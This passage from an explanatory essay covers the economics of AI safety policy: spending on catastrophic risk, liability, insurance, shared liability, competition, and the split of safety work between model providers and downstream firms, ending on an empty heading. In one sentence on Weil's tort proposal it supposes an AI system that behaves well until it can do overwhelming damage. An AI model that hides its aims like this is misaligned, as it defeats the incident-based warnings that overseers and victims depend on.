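Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. With a 1 percent risk and a low effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so society should spend nearly 1.8 percent of income.

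The full model gives much higher figures because it calculates how effectiveness changes with spending. Its baseline assumes that at most half of the 1 percent risk can be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

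| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

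If safety work is very effective, the best amount to spend is lower than in the baseline, because less money is needed. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions and no weight on future generations. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. The zeros come from combinations of low risk and ineffective spending. Making safety work five times less effective than in the baseline is enough to reduce the best amount to zero.

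These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. For example, the simulations treat every risk between 0 and 2 percent as equally likely, and no data support that choice over another. The average is therefore a poor target for a budget.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Because a firm may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, Weil proposes charging it for catastrophic risk after smaller accidents, when it can still pay. If an AI system causes modest harm that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took.

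In the example of the $400 billion developer, ordinary liability leaves $460 million of the expected harm out of the firm's costs. If the same weakness in the model also has a 1 percent chance of causing a minor incident that does $10 million of harm, a punitive award of $46 billion for that incident would add the missing $460 million to the firm's expected costs. The firm could pay the award, and a safeguard that halved both risks for $100 million would now be well worth buying.

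The award would be 4,600 times the harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so US law would have to change before courts could uphold such an award. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, so strict liability would lose its main advantage.

A firm might also prevent the minor incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the example, a $5 million filter that stopped only the small accidents would remove the whole threat of punitive damages, along with the warnings those accidents provide. One reply to this objection, in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Firms would then owe large sums only for incidents whose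 prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. That is the right principle, but a court would need to know how the two risks are connected, and experts may disagree about that.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for making liability the main instrument, but accepts that the scheme deters only disasters associated with smaller and more likely incidents. An AI system that behaved well until it could do overwhelming damage would produce no such incidents. Weil is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Their position is stronger for harms that give no warning, since a rule that applies before release doesn't need an accident to trigger it.

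### Compulsory insurance

Firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A firm that cares only about its expected profit would buy no such insurance.

Compulsory insurance makes people pay now for harm they might cause later. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium alone is $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful its customers are, cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent lowers the premium by $500.

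If the insurer can't see how much care a customer takes, insurance can make matters worse. The premium stays the same whatever the customer does, so a fully insured customer interested only in money takes no care at all. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its staff. Much AI safety work is similarly hard to check. An insurer can confirm that a developer ran a test, but has a harder time telling whether the test was any good.

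Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews insurers' record in other industries. Some insurers have audited the firms they insure, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have charged too little to win market share, or encouraged firms to meet requirements only superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because a firm's own customers do little to discipline it for such accidents.

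Trout recommends a narrow requirement under which a few major AI developers would have to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single specialised insurer they jointly own. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut it and could compare safety practices across the industry, but it would have to set premiums for a kind of disaster that has never occurred. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The company did not fund the research but could gain from such a requirement.

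Even a good insurer can cover only part of a very large loss. If the developer worth $400 billion had to buy $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium would be $100 million. With its own assets also at risk, the firm would take into account $140 million of the $500 million expected harm. Halving the risk would save it $70 million, less than the safeguard's $100 million cost. Cover for the full $5 trillion would be enough to justify the safeguard, but a claim that large would bankrupt the insurer. According to Harvard's (2026) announcement of a talk, Weil's framework combines punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

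### Liability shared among developers

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a leading AI developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Friedman bases this on the guaranty associations of US states, through which insurers cover the claims of an insurer that has failed. A formula would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, using inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

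If five developers worth $400 billion each shared liability, they could together pay $2 trillion. The industry would then bear $200 million of the $500 million in expected harm, instead of $40 million. But the firm that creates the risk can still lose only its own $400 billion, so its incentive to take care barely changes. Its competitors bear the extra $160 million, and the scheme works only if they can make that firm more careful. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on audits.

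They would have good reason to try, and they understand the technology better than a regulator does. They might still fail, because a developer has little reason to open its systems to competitors, who can't force it to unless the law or a contract gives them the power. The formula also has the weakness of a crude harm tax, because a developer that becomes safer still owes the same share if its computing power and revenue don't fall. The fund could run short when victims needed it, since a disaster bad enough to ruin one AI company would probably reduce the value of the others.

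Friedman discusses the worry that firms will take more risks if others pay for the harm. The simplest safeguard is to make other firms pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. Friedman hesitates to apply this rule without exception, because the failing firm might be close to a major safety advance, or its staff and technology might pass to a less careful owner. But exempting such firms would weaken the incentive to be careful for developers that could claim to be indispensable. Shared liability would benefit victims even if it made no firm more careful.

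### Liability and research

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product research among manufacturing firms, while very high costs were associated with less. They compared firms' liability costs with their research intensity (research spending relative to sales) to test the common objection from firms that liability discourages research, including research that would make products safer. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production processes, which fits the growing importance of lawsuits over defective designs.

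Viscusi's later article for the Cato Institute cautions that cause and effect are hard to separate in these data. Industries with many patents and rapid technological change also had higher liability costs relative to sales. New products may attract lawsuits, so part of the link may run from research to liability. Viscusi takes the higher costs as a sign that courts dislike unfamiliar technologies, and argues that large, unpredictable punitive awards discourage useful products.

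Medical implants provide a cleaner test, because the increase in liability came from outside the firms under study. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden rise in the liability risk of US companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. It compares the change in implant innovation with the change in technologies that the rise did not affect. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while patents in polymers, the suppliers' own field, showed no significant drop.

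Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading medical device firms with the firms' new products. After lawsuits in a device category, the defendants and other firms in that category introduced fewer new products there. New product introductions did not decline in other categories, and the firms did not slow their patenting. They seem to have kept inventing but become more reluctant to sell in the categories where lawsuits had occurred.

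Perceived danger can also increase research on safety. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), by the same two economists, examined radiation scanners after heavy press coverage in late 2009 of patients given excessive doses. Compared with other devices, the scanners had more patents for technologies that reduce radiation risk, and more new products. The pressure came largely from worried buyers, so this is only indirect evidence about liability.

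Counts of patents and products don't measure safety, because an implant missing from the market might have helped patients or injured them. *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (Garber, 1993), which drew on interviews at three drug companies, found that liability encouraged safer designs for medical devices but also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial.

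The victims in the device studies were mostly patients rather than outsiders. When a product endangers outsiders, a fall in its sales may be part of liability's purpose. The results are most useful as a warning that AI developers may respond to high liability by withdrawing a model or no longer selling to risky customers. This is cheaper than making the model safer, and sometimes it is also the better outcome.

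## What competition for customers has done to safety

Competition affects how much a firm fears losing customers over an unsafe product. With more rivals in the market, unhappy customers have more places to go, and a safer firm has a reason to advertise its safety, as Chrysler did with its air bags. But rivals also push prices down, so a firm loses less profit when a customer leaves.

These effects oppose each other. In a hypothetical case, a firm has 10 million customers and the same risk figures as the benchmark example, and pays no damages. An accident harms only its customers, some of whom then leave.

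| Rivals | Profit lost per departing customer | Customers who leave after an accident | Firm's loss from an accident | Safety spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 10% | $100 million | nothing | 10% |
| A few | $60 | 50% | $300 million | $11.0 million | 3.3% |
| Many | $15 | 90% | $135 million | $3.0 million | 7.4% |

These numbers are invented, and different numbers would make safety rise or fall steadily as the number of rivals grows, so economic theory alone can't settle whether competition makes products safer.

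If an accident harms only outsiders and customers don't mind, no customers leave and the firm's loss is zero in every row. Competition then only lets customers leave for a cheaper, faster or laxer product. So competition should improve safety where customers bear the harm and can see it, and reduce safety where outsiders bear it. Economists have measured the effects of competition or thin profits in three industries that differ in who bears the harm and whether customers can see it.

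| Industry | Who bears the harm | How soon the harm shows | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions testing | Mostly people who breathe the air | Slowly, and almost never traceable to one car | State auditors |
| Nuclear power | The owner in a shutdown, the neighbours in a disaster | Small faults at once, a disaster perhaps never | A regulator that can close a plant |
| Airlines | Passengers, crew and the airline itself | At once | A federal safety agency |

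### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and petrol stations to test vehicle emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a test station can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that ought to fail. Most stations also do repairs, which are worth far more to them than the test fee, and an owner whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the next year.

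Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after adjusting for the neighbourhood, the year and the car's model, age and mileage. Since 93 percent of cars pass, even the smaller figure means that about one in every 100 cars that would have failed gets through for each additional rival.

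Two comparisons make it unlikely that stations close together have higher pass rates only because they learn from each other or serve better cars. The sample included 442 stations that tested only fleets, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and had no public customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The second comparison relies on a trick mechanics can use to help a car pass, which is to erase its stored fault codes before the test. This leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete until someone drives it for a while. New York accepted two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made the trick harder. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

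New stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did. They had few regular customers, could not offer an introductory price, and often closed within two years. Leniency is one of the few ways such a firm can win business quickly.

State auditors were active throughout. In 2010 they carried out nearly 7,000 audits, at least one at each station, then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stricter emissions limits don't necessarily help either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

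### The first rival in Chile

An effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point is small enough to ignore, but a later study suggests that a large effect was unlikely to be found in New York. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each town. Between 2015 and 2024 it let new firms into 13 markets, many of them small. The study uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars at the same stations before and after a rival arrived, with 49 markets without new entrants as a control.

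When a new emissions-testing station entered a market, the pass rate at existing stations rose by about 5 percentage points from 90 percent, so they rejected about half as many cars as before. The rise was largest where the new station ended a monopoly, and further rivals added little. It began about six months before the new station opened. Existing stations knew about the entry well in advance, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that they were building a reputation for easy passes. The estimate is smaller and noisier if the model leaves out each station's own long-run trend, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

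This explains the New York result fairly well. A New York station with no rival within two blocks probably has several a short drive away, so its customers can already shop around. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found virtually no effect. Most of the damage seems to come from the first rival. If AI is similar, one developer leaving a market with several would only slightly reduce the pressure on the others.

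In a Chilean town with two vehicle inspection firms, both would do better if both tested honestly, because they share a fixed pool of drivers either way and a firm that cheats can lose its concession. Yet they cheat, apparently because neither can trust the other not to. Economists call this a race to the bottom, an equilibrium in which rivals each choose less safety than they would choose jointly. The firms cheated despite frequent unannounced visits and a system that eventually sent test results to the ministry in real time. Barahona and colleagues conclude that the government should make firms compete for the right to be the only inspector in a town. Where that is politically impossible, it could assign each driver to a station and charge for switching.

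Chilean stations also check brakes, lights and steering, which allows a test of the prediction within a single industry. Bad brakes endanger the driver, so drivers should want an honest safety check more than an honest emissions test. Yet the pass rate for safety checks also rose by about 5 points, much as it did for emissions tests. Air pollution near the affected stations rose by about 20 percent, but the study found no effect on road accidents. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learned about the faults even when the car passed, and then repaired them or drove more carefully. That would fit the prediction, but accidents have so many causes that the study could easily have missed a small increase.

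The pollution estimate looks too high. For Santiago, where competition is strongest, Barahona and colleagues calculate that vehicle emissions are 31 percent higher than they would be with a single inspector. With a similar increase in the 13 markets, total pollution would rise by 20 percent only if vehicles produced nearly two-thirds of the fine particles in the air. Barahona and colleagues also cite a California study in which repairs after a failed test had no measurable effect on air quality. The evidence that competition corrupts the test is much stronger than the evidence on how much harm resulted.

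AI developers who could choose among competing testing companies would have the same reason as drivers to prefer a lenient one. The comparison fits AI products less well. Stations in New York and Chile didn't compete on price, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer, whereas an AI developer can also attract customers with a cheaper or more capable model. But some customers want a model that will help them harm other people, and a developer that refuses them loses their business to one that doesn't.

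### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

In theory, competition should make nuclear power less safe, because outsiders would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

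Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales, and concluded that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports declines in fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, so the safety improvement did not come from running them less.

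Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. Once a reactor is built, it is cheap to run, so its owner earns a large margin on every hour of operation. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. A fault that shuts it down for 30 days costs the owner $21.6 million, not counting repairs. A regulated utility has less reason to worry about such losses, because regulators set its prices to cover its costs.

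The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned emergency shutdowns, and found much smaller and less significant effects. They found no significant effect when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The replication covers only emergency shutdowns, but it removes much of the case that competition made reactors safer. It also doesn't support the original fear that competition would make them less safe, because the shutdowns did not become more frequent.

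The benefits also seem to depend on where a plant operates. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the analysis to reactors around the world and found that the effect of market reforms on reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability is not the same as safety, but Hausman's explanation works only if owners respond to the profit from keeping a plant running, and Benson's results suggest that owners do not respond this way everywhere.

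Competition here had little to do with customers choosing a safer product, because a household can't tell which reactor its electricity came from. The owner cared about small faults because they interrupted its revenue, and Hausman stresses that this relied on a strong regulator that could close plants it considered unsafe. Because of the regulator, a danger to the neighbours could also lose the owner money. Hausman also warns that the chance of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect.

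An AI developer also loses revenue when it has to take a model offline, so it has good reason to prevent failures that interrupt its service. But it can keep earning money from a model that helps a fraudster or a hacker, and unless someone can stop the model's sale, the developer may lose nothing from that harm. The nuclear data are even less informative about AI catastrophes, because small faults in a reactor are at least plausibly related to large ones, while an AI model that rarely crashes may still be dangerous.

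### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines have stronger reasons to care about safety than firms in either of the other industries. A crash kills their own customers and staff, destroys an expensive aircraft and makes the news the same day. If thin profits reduce safety even among airlines, they probably do so in other industries too.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. The lag matters because accidents also reduce profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

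The basic estimate is only borderline significant. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with itself in other years, so the link isn't just due to well-managed airlines being both more profitable and safer. The link appears to be concentrated among smaller airlines, for which the estimates are two to three times as large. The largest airlines show no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money for safety in a bad year, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US safety regulator, may watch them more closely.

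Rose measured profit rather than the number of rivals, so the study doesn't test whether competition lowers profits enough to make flying more dangerous. The data showed no rise in accident risk after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, though a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. In one version of Rose's model, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year as technology and other conditions improved, so one year's improvement fully offset the effect of a 7.6-point drop in profit.

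A later study casts doubt on the rule that poorer airlines are less safe. According to a Brigham Young University announcement, Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results departed from its profit goal, in either direction, the chance of an accident fell by 7 percent. Managers close to a target may cut maintenance or training to reach it, perhaps without consciously trading safety for money. Rose and Madsen measured different things in different periods, so they could both be right. In either case an airline's finances affect its safety, but regulators who followed Rose would inspect the least profitable airlines, while those who followed Madsen would inspect airlines just short of their targets.

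Passengers probably did little to enforce safety. Rose's two accident rates differ by one accident in every 4 million departures, which is far too small a difference for a traveller to notice. The good record more likely came from regulation and the airlines' own losses from accidents. AI developers that lose money, or are close to a target that matters to investors, may likewise cut safety work their customers can't see. They also have less to lose from a failure if it harms only outsiders.

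### Rivalry among AI developers

Competition should make AI products better at avoiding the mistakes that users notice. If a bookkeeping program loses invoices or a coding assistant deletes files, customers find out quickly and can switch. Emissions testing is the closer parallel for harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that test a model longer may lose market share to less cautious rivals.

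A large enough disaster could drive customers away from every developer, including the careful ones. Trout compares this with Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that damaged the reputation of the whole US nuclear industry. If such an accident would cost AI developers a total of $100 billion in lost business, a precaution that made it 0.1 percentage points less likely would be worth $100 million to a firm that had the whole market. It would be worth $10 million to one of ten equal firms, and the other $90 million of benefit would go to its rivals.

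## How safety work is split between model makers and the firms that build on them

Many AI products involve at least two firms. A provider trains a general model, and downstream firms adapt it for customers such as hospitals, law offices or travellers. The provider's safety work improves every product built on the model. A downstream firm knows its customers better than the provider does, including which mistakes would hurt them.

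Model providers and the downstream firms that build on their models each have a reason to leave safety work to the other. A provider pays for work whose benefits go largely to other firms, and it can expect a downstream firm with a reputation to protect to fix some of what the provider neglects. A downstream firm that buys a safer model has less reason to collect its own safety data. The product becomes less safe only if neither firm makes up for what the other leaves undone.

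### The provider's choice

Tsoy models one provider and several competing downstream firms, which act in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data to train its model on.
2. Each downstream firm bargains with the provider over a fee for access.
3. Each downstream firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The downstream firms choose how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy all of it.

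Only the downstream firms suffer directly from accidents, through lost reputation or fines. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b measures how much imperfect training adds to it. A higher β means accidents fall faster as data grows. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it is less relevant to the firm's task. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own.

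A downstream firm adds data until one more example saves no more than it costs. It reaches that point at a fixed total amount of data, regardless of who supplied it. For each example the provider adds, the firm adds one fewer, until the firm adds none.

Suppose each of 20 firms wants a total worth 300 of its own examples. An example costs a downstream firm $10 and the provider $1, ρ is 0.5, and the provider gets half of each firm's gain through a fixed fee. The provider will collect 2,500 examples, which are worth 50 of a firm's own examples to each firm. This costs the provider $2,500 and saves the firms $10,000, of which the provider receives $5,000. Collecting 10,000 examples would cost $10,000 and save the firms $20,000, which is the best outcome for all 21 companies together. But the provider's half of those savings, $10,000, would only cover its costs, so it stops at 2,500.

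Downstream firms underpay the provider for safety work because it bargains with each firm separately, after it has spent the money. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but no single negotiation achieves this. Per-use fees make the problem worse than fixed subscriptions do, because they leave the provider with a smaller share of the gain.

In this example the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because every firm still brings its total to 300. Underinvestment would make them less safe if the best amount of provider data were worth more than 300 to each firm, which can happen when a provider serves very many firms.

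### Competition between downstream firms

A downstream firm with a safer product has lower accident costs, so it can produce more and take sales from its rivals. The firm gains those sales, but the industry as a whole gains much less because the rivals lose them. Tsoy finds that downstream firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The table uses the formulas to show how the number of firms matters. It assumes that β is 1 and that the products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). It sets the safety data behind each product at 100 for a two-firm market and leaves out the provider's contribution for simplicity.

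| Safety data behind each product | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| What each firm chooses | 100 | 67 |
| What would maximise industry profit | 87 | 33 |
| What would be best for firms and customers, leaving out harm that firms don't pay for | 115 | 65 |

With ten firms, each invests twice as much in safety as would be best for the industry as a whole, but a third less than it would with only one rival. Each firm sells less when there are more of them, so a saving on every unit is worth less to it. A model provider invests more as the number of firms grows, because it can collect fees from more customers. In a large enough market, the provider may do all the safety work.

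The last row leaves out any accident harm that doesn't cost the firms money, so firms that invest "too much" by these measures may still invest too little for the people their products hurt. Counting harm to customers usually raises the best level of safety, but Tsoy notes that it may not if training can't remove most of the harm, because safer products sell more and the extra sales may cause more harm than the training prevents.

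Tsoy also argues that competition among providers would lower access fees without changing safety investment. This depends on downstream firms choosing a provider before any safety work begins and finding it costly to switch. Under these conditions, a provider can't win customers by releasing sooner, so we can infer little from the result about rivalry between the leading developers. When firms build on a freely downloadable model, no provider has a financial stake in their safety, and Tsoy finds that their products generally receive less safety work.

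### Standards, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard reduces safety only if it is so strict that firms stop using AI or the provider leaves the market. In the example with 20 firms, a standard of 250 for finished products would change nothing, because the firms already reach 300. A standard of 400 would make them add more data, and the provider would do at least as much as before.

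A standard for the provider's model alone may not make the finished products any safer. If a regulator required 10,000 examples from the provider, the downstream firms would cut their own work and still stop at 300. The rule would save the companies $2,500 in total. To raise the safety of the finished products, the regulator would have to require more than 90,000 examples. The provider would then spend over $90,000 on safety data and recover only about $30,000 through fees, so it might withdraw.

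The effect of a subsidy also depends on which firms receive it. If β is 1, halving the cost of the downstream firms' data would raise their target from 300 to about 424, as would a fine that doubled the cost of accidents. A subsidy to the provider would only shift safety work from the downstream firms to the provider, unless the provider was already doing all of it. In that case, subsidizing the provider would make the products safer, while subsidizing the downstream firms might do nothing. Subsidies raise both profits and safety but need public money, while fines and standards reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

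These results assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly. The emissions tests in New York and Chile show how hard that can be, even when inspectors only have to measure exhaust gases.

### A weak standard that makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the downstream firm can leave the product less safe than no standard would.

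In the simplest case that Laufer and colleagues study, a provider and one downstream firm share revenue that rises with the product's safety. The provider first brings the product to an initial level of safety, and the downstream firm then adds to it. Each pays the square of the amount it adds, so large improvements by one firm are expensive. In the table, revenue equals the final level of safety and the two firms split it equally. Laufer and colleagues work through the standard of 0.49 and the pair of standards in the last row, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

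| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the downstream firm | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

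Without a standard, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the provider does, because beyond that point more safety costs the firm more than its half of the extra revenue. If the provider does less, the product's safety falls by the same amount and the provider loses revenue.

A standard of 0.49 forces the downstream firm to do any safety work the provider leaves undone. The provider can then stop all its safety work, and final safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The provider saves 0.0625 in costs and loses 0.005 in revenue. The downstream firm does nearly twice as much work for almost no profit, but it stays because it would earn nothing by leaving the market.

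Every standard between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way, even though the unregulated product already meets it, and the lowest does the most damage. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes. If the rules apply only to that company, it may do more safety work while the developer of the underlying model does less.

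Renegotiating the revenue split doesn't solve the problem. If the two firms choose the split with the highest joint profit after the regulator announces the 0.49 standard, the provider takes 88 percent of the revenue and does half the safety work, but the product still ends up at 0.49.

Standards for both firms can make the product safer and raise each firm's profit, as in the last row. The firms couldn't reach that outcome through an informal agreement. Once the provider had added 0.5, the downstream firm could break its promise, add only 0.25 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.25. The provider would expect this and add less from the start. A legal standard makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some AI firms ask for regulation.

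In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that some weak standard for the downstream firm backfires whenever, without regulation, both firms would invest in both qualities. This holds when safety and performance are cheaper to improve together, and when improving one makes the other somewhat more expensive to improve. A standard for the provider alone never backfires.

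A standard also can't backfire if the firms would do no safety work without it. That can happen with external harm, because buyers may pay nothing extra to protect outsiders. The risk of backfiring is greatest for kinds of safety that the market already supplies.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their model's lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The costs probably matter most. Tsoy's downstream firms pay the same for every example, so they make up any shortfall in full even without a standard, and a weak standard gives the provider no new opportunity to cut its work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm makes up the shortfall because the standard forces it to.

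Tsoy's result doesn't seem to require competition, because the formulas give the same response when the downstream firms' products barely compete. Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition between downstream firms would change their result.

The provider's incentive to do safety work also depends on when its payment is set. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it earns less if it leaves more for the downstream firm. Laufer and colleagues instead fix the provider's share of revenue before the work begins, so the provider can shift costs to the downstream firm without reducing its share.

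Tsoy's assumptions fit common errors that a downstream firm can correct with more examples, such as a chatbot's bad advice about cancellations. They fit less well if the firm can't retrain the model, or if the fault would be very expensive to fix downstream. A small company that buys access at a published price also has little chance to negotiate a discount for poor safety work. In these cases, a weak standard for the downstream firm alone is riskier. Adding a standard for the provider is a sensible precaution, because a moderate one does not make the product less safe under either economic model.

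### Liability for hallucinations

Legislators also have to decide which firm should pay when an AI system causes harm. Tsoy finds that dividing a given amount of liability differently between the provider and the downstream firms changes neither safety nor profits, because a provider that has to pay part of the damages charges a higher access fee. Adding new liability to what the downstream firms already owe gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable and so reduces the return on safety work. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

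The division matters if users can't see how much safety work the developer has done. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) study this case in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. A hallucination is a plausible but false output. In their model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer asks an AI system whether to take a risky action that could harm a client. The expert can invest in checking the answer, and the developer can invest in making the system more accurate, but the expert can't observe the developer's investment.

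If the expert is liable, the expert checks the system whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost of checking. But the developer has no reason to improve accuracy, because it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to avoid paying damages, while the expert may become careless.

In the paper's numerical example, the risky action is worth 4 to the expert. It has a 30 percent chance of turning out badly, which would harm the client by 20 and the expert's reputation by 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. A liable expert won't use a system that is reliable less than 14 percent of the time. Between 14 and 89 percent, the expert uses it and checks any answer that favours the risky action. Above 89 percent, the expert uses it without checking. If the developer is liable instead, the expert never checks.

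De Chiara and colleagues compare expert liability and developer liability by the combined profit of the developer and the expert after compensation. Expert liability can be better only where it leads the expert to check. In the numerical example, it is better until the technology's starting reliability reaches about 65 percent. Above that point, developer liability is better, and the developer then raises reliability to about 76 percent. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

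That comparison assumes that clients receive full compensation. At the 65 percent switching point, a use of the system harms the client about 1 percent of the time if the expert is liable and 3.6 percent of the time if the developer is. The two rules still produce the same combined profit because, when the developer is liable, the expert saves money by skipping the checks and takes more risky actions that turn out well. If some victims never receive compensation, combined profit understates the case for expert liability. The case is weaker if the expert can't afford to pay damages, and earlier work by Hay and Spier found that making the manufacturer cover the shortfall can then be desirable.

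An expert who cares a lot about reputation may respond to developer liability by checking too often or by avoiding a useful system altogether. If experts get better at catching hallucinations, a liable developer pays damages less often and may invest less in accuracy.

A court could make the developer liable only if the expert had checked the answer. This can encourage checking without removing the developer's reason to invest, so expert liability is the best rule in fewer cases. But some experts would check only to escape liability, and they would have to prove in court that they had checked. Once a system was so accurate that experts stopped checking, the developer would escape liability and stop investing in accuracy.

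If experts could see how accurate a system was, holding them liable would lead them to check its output the right amount and the developer to invest the right amount, because the developer could charge more for a better system. When experts can't see this, a developer can still give customers a reason to trust it by voluntarily accepting liability. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages customers to use the software and commits Microsoft to doing more to prevent infringement.

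## Races in which the first firm gains most

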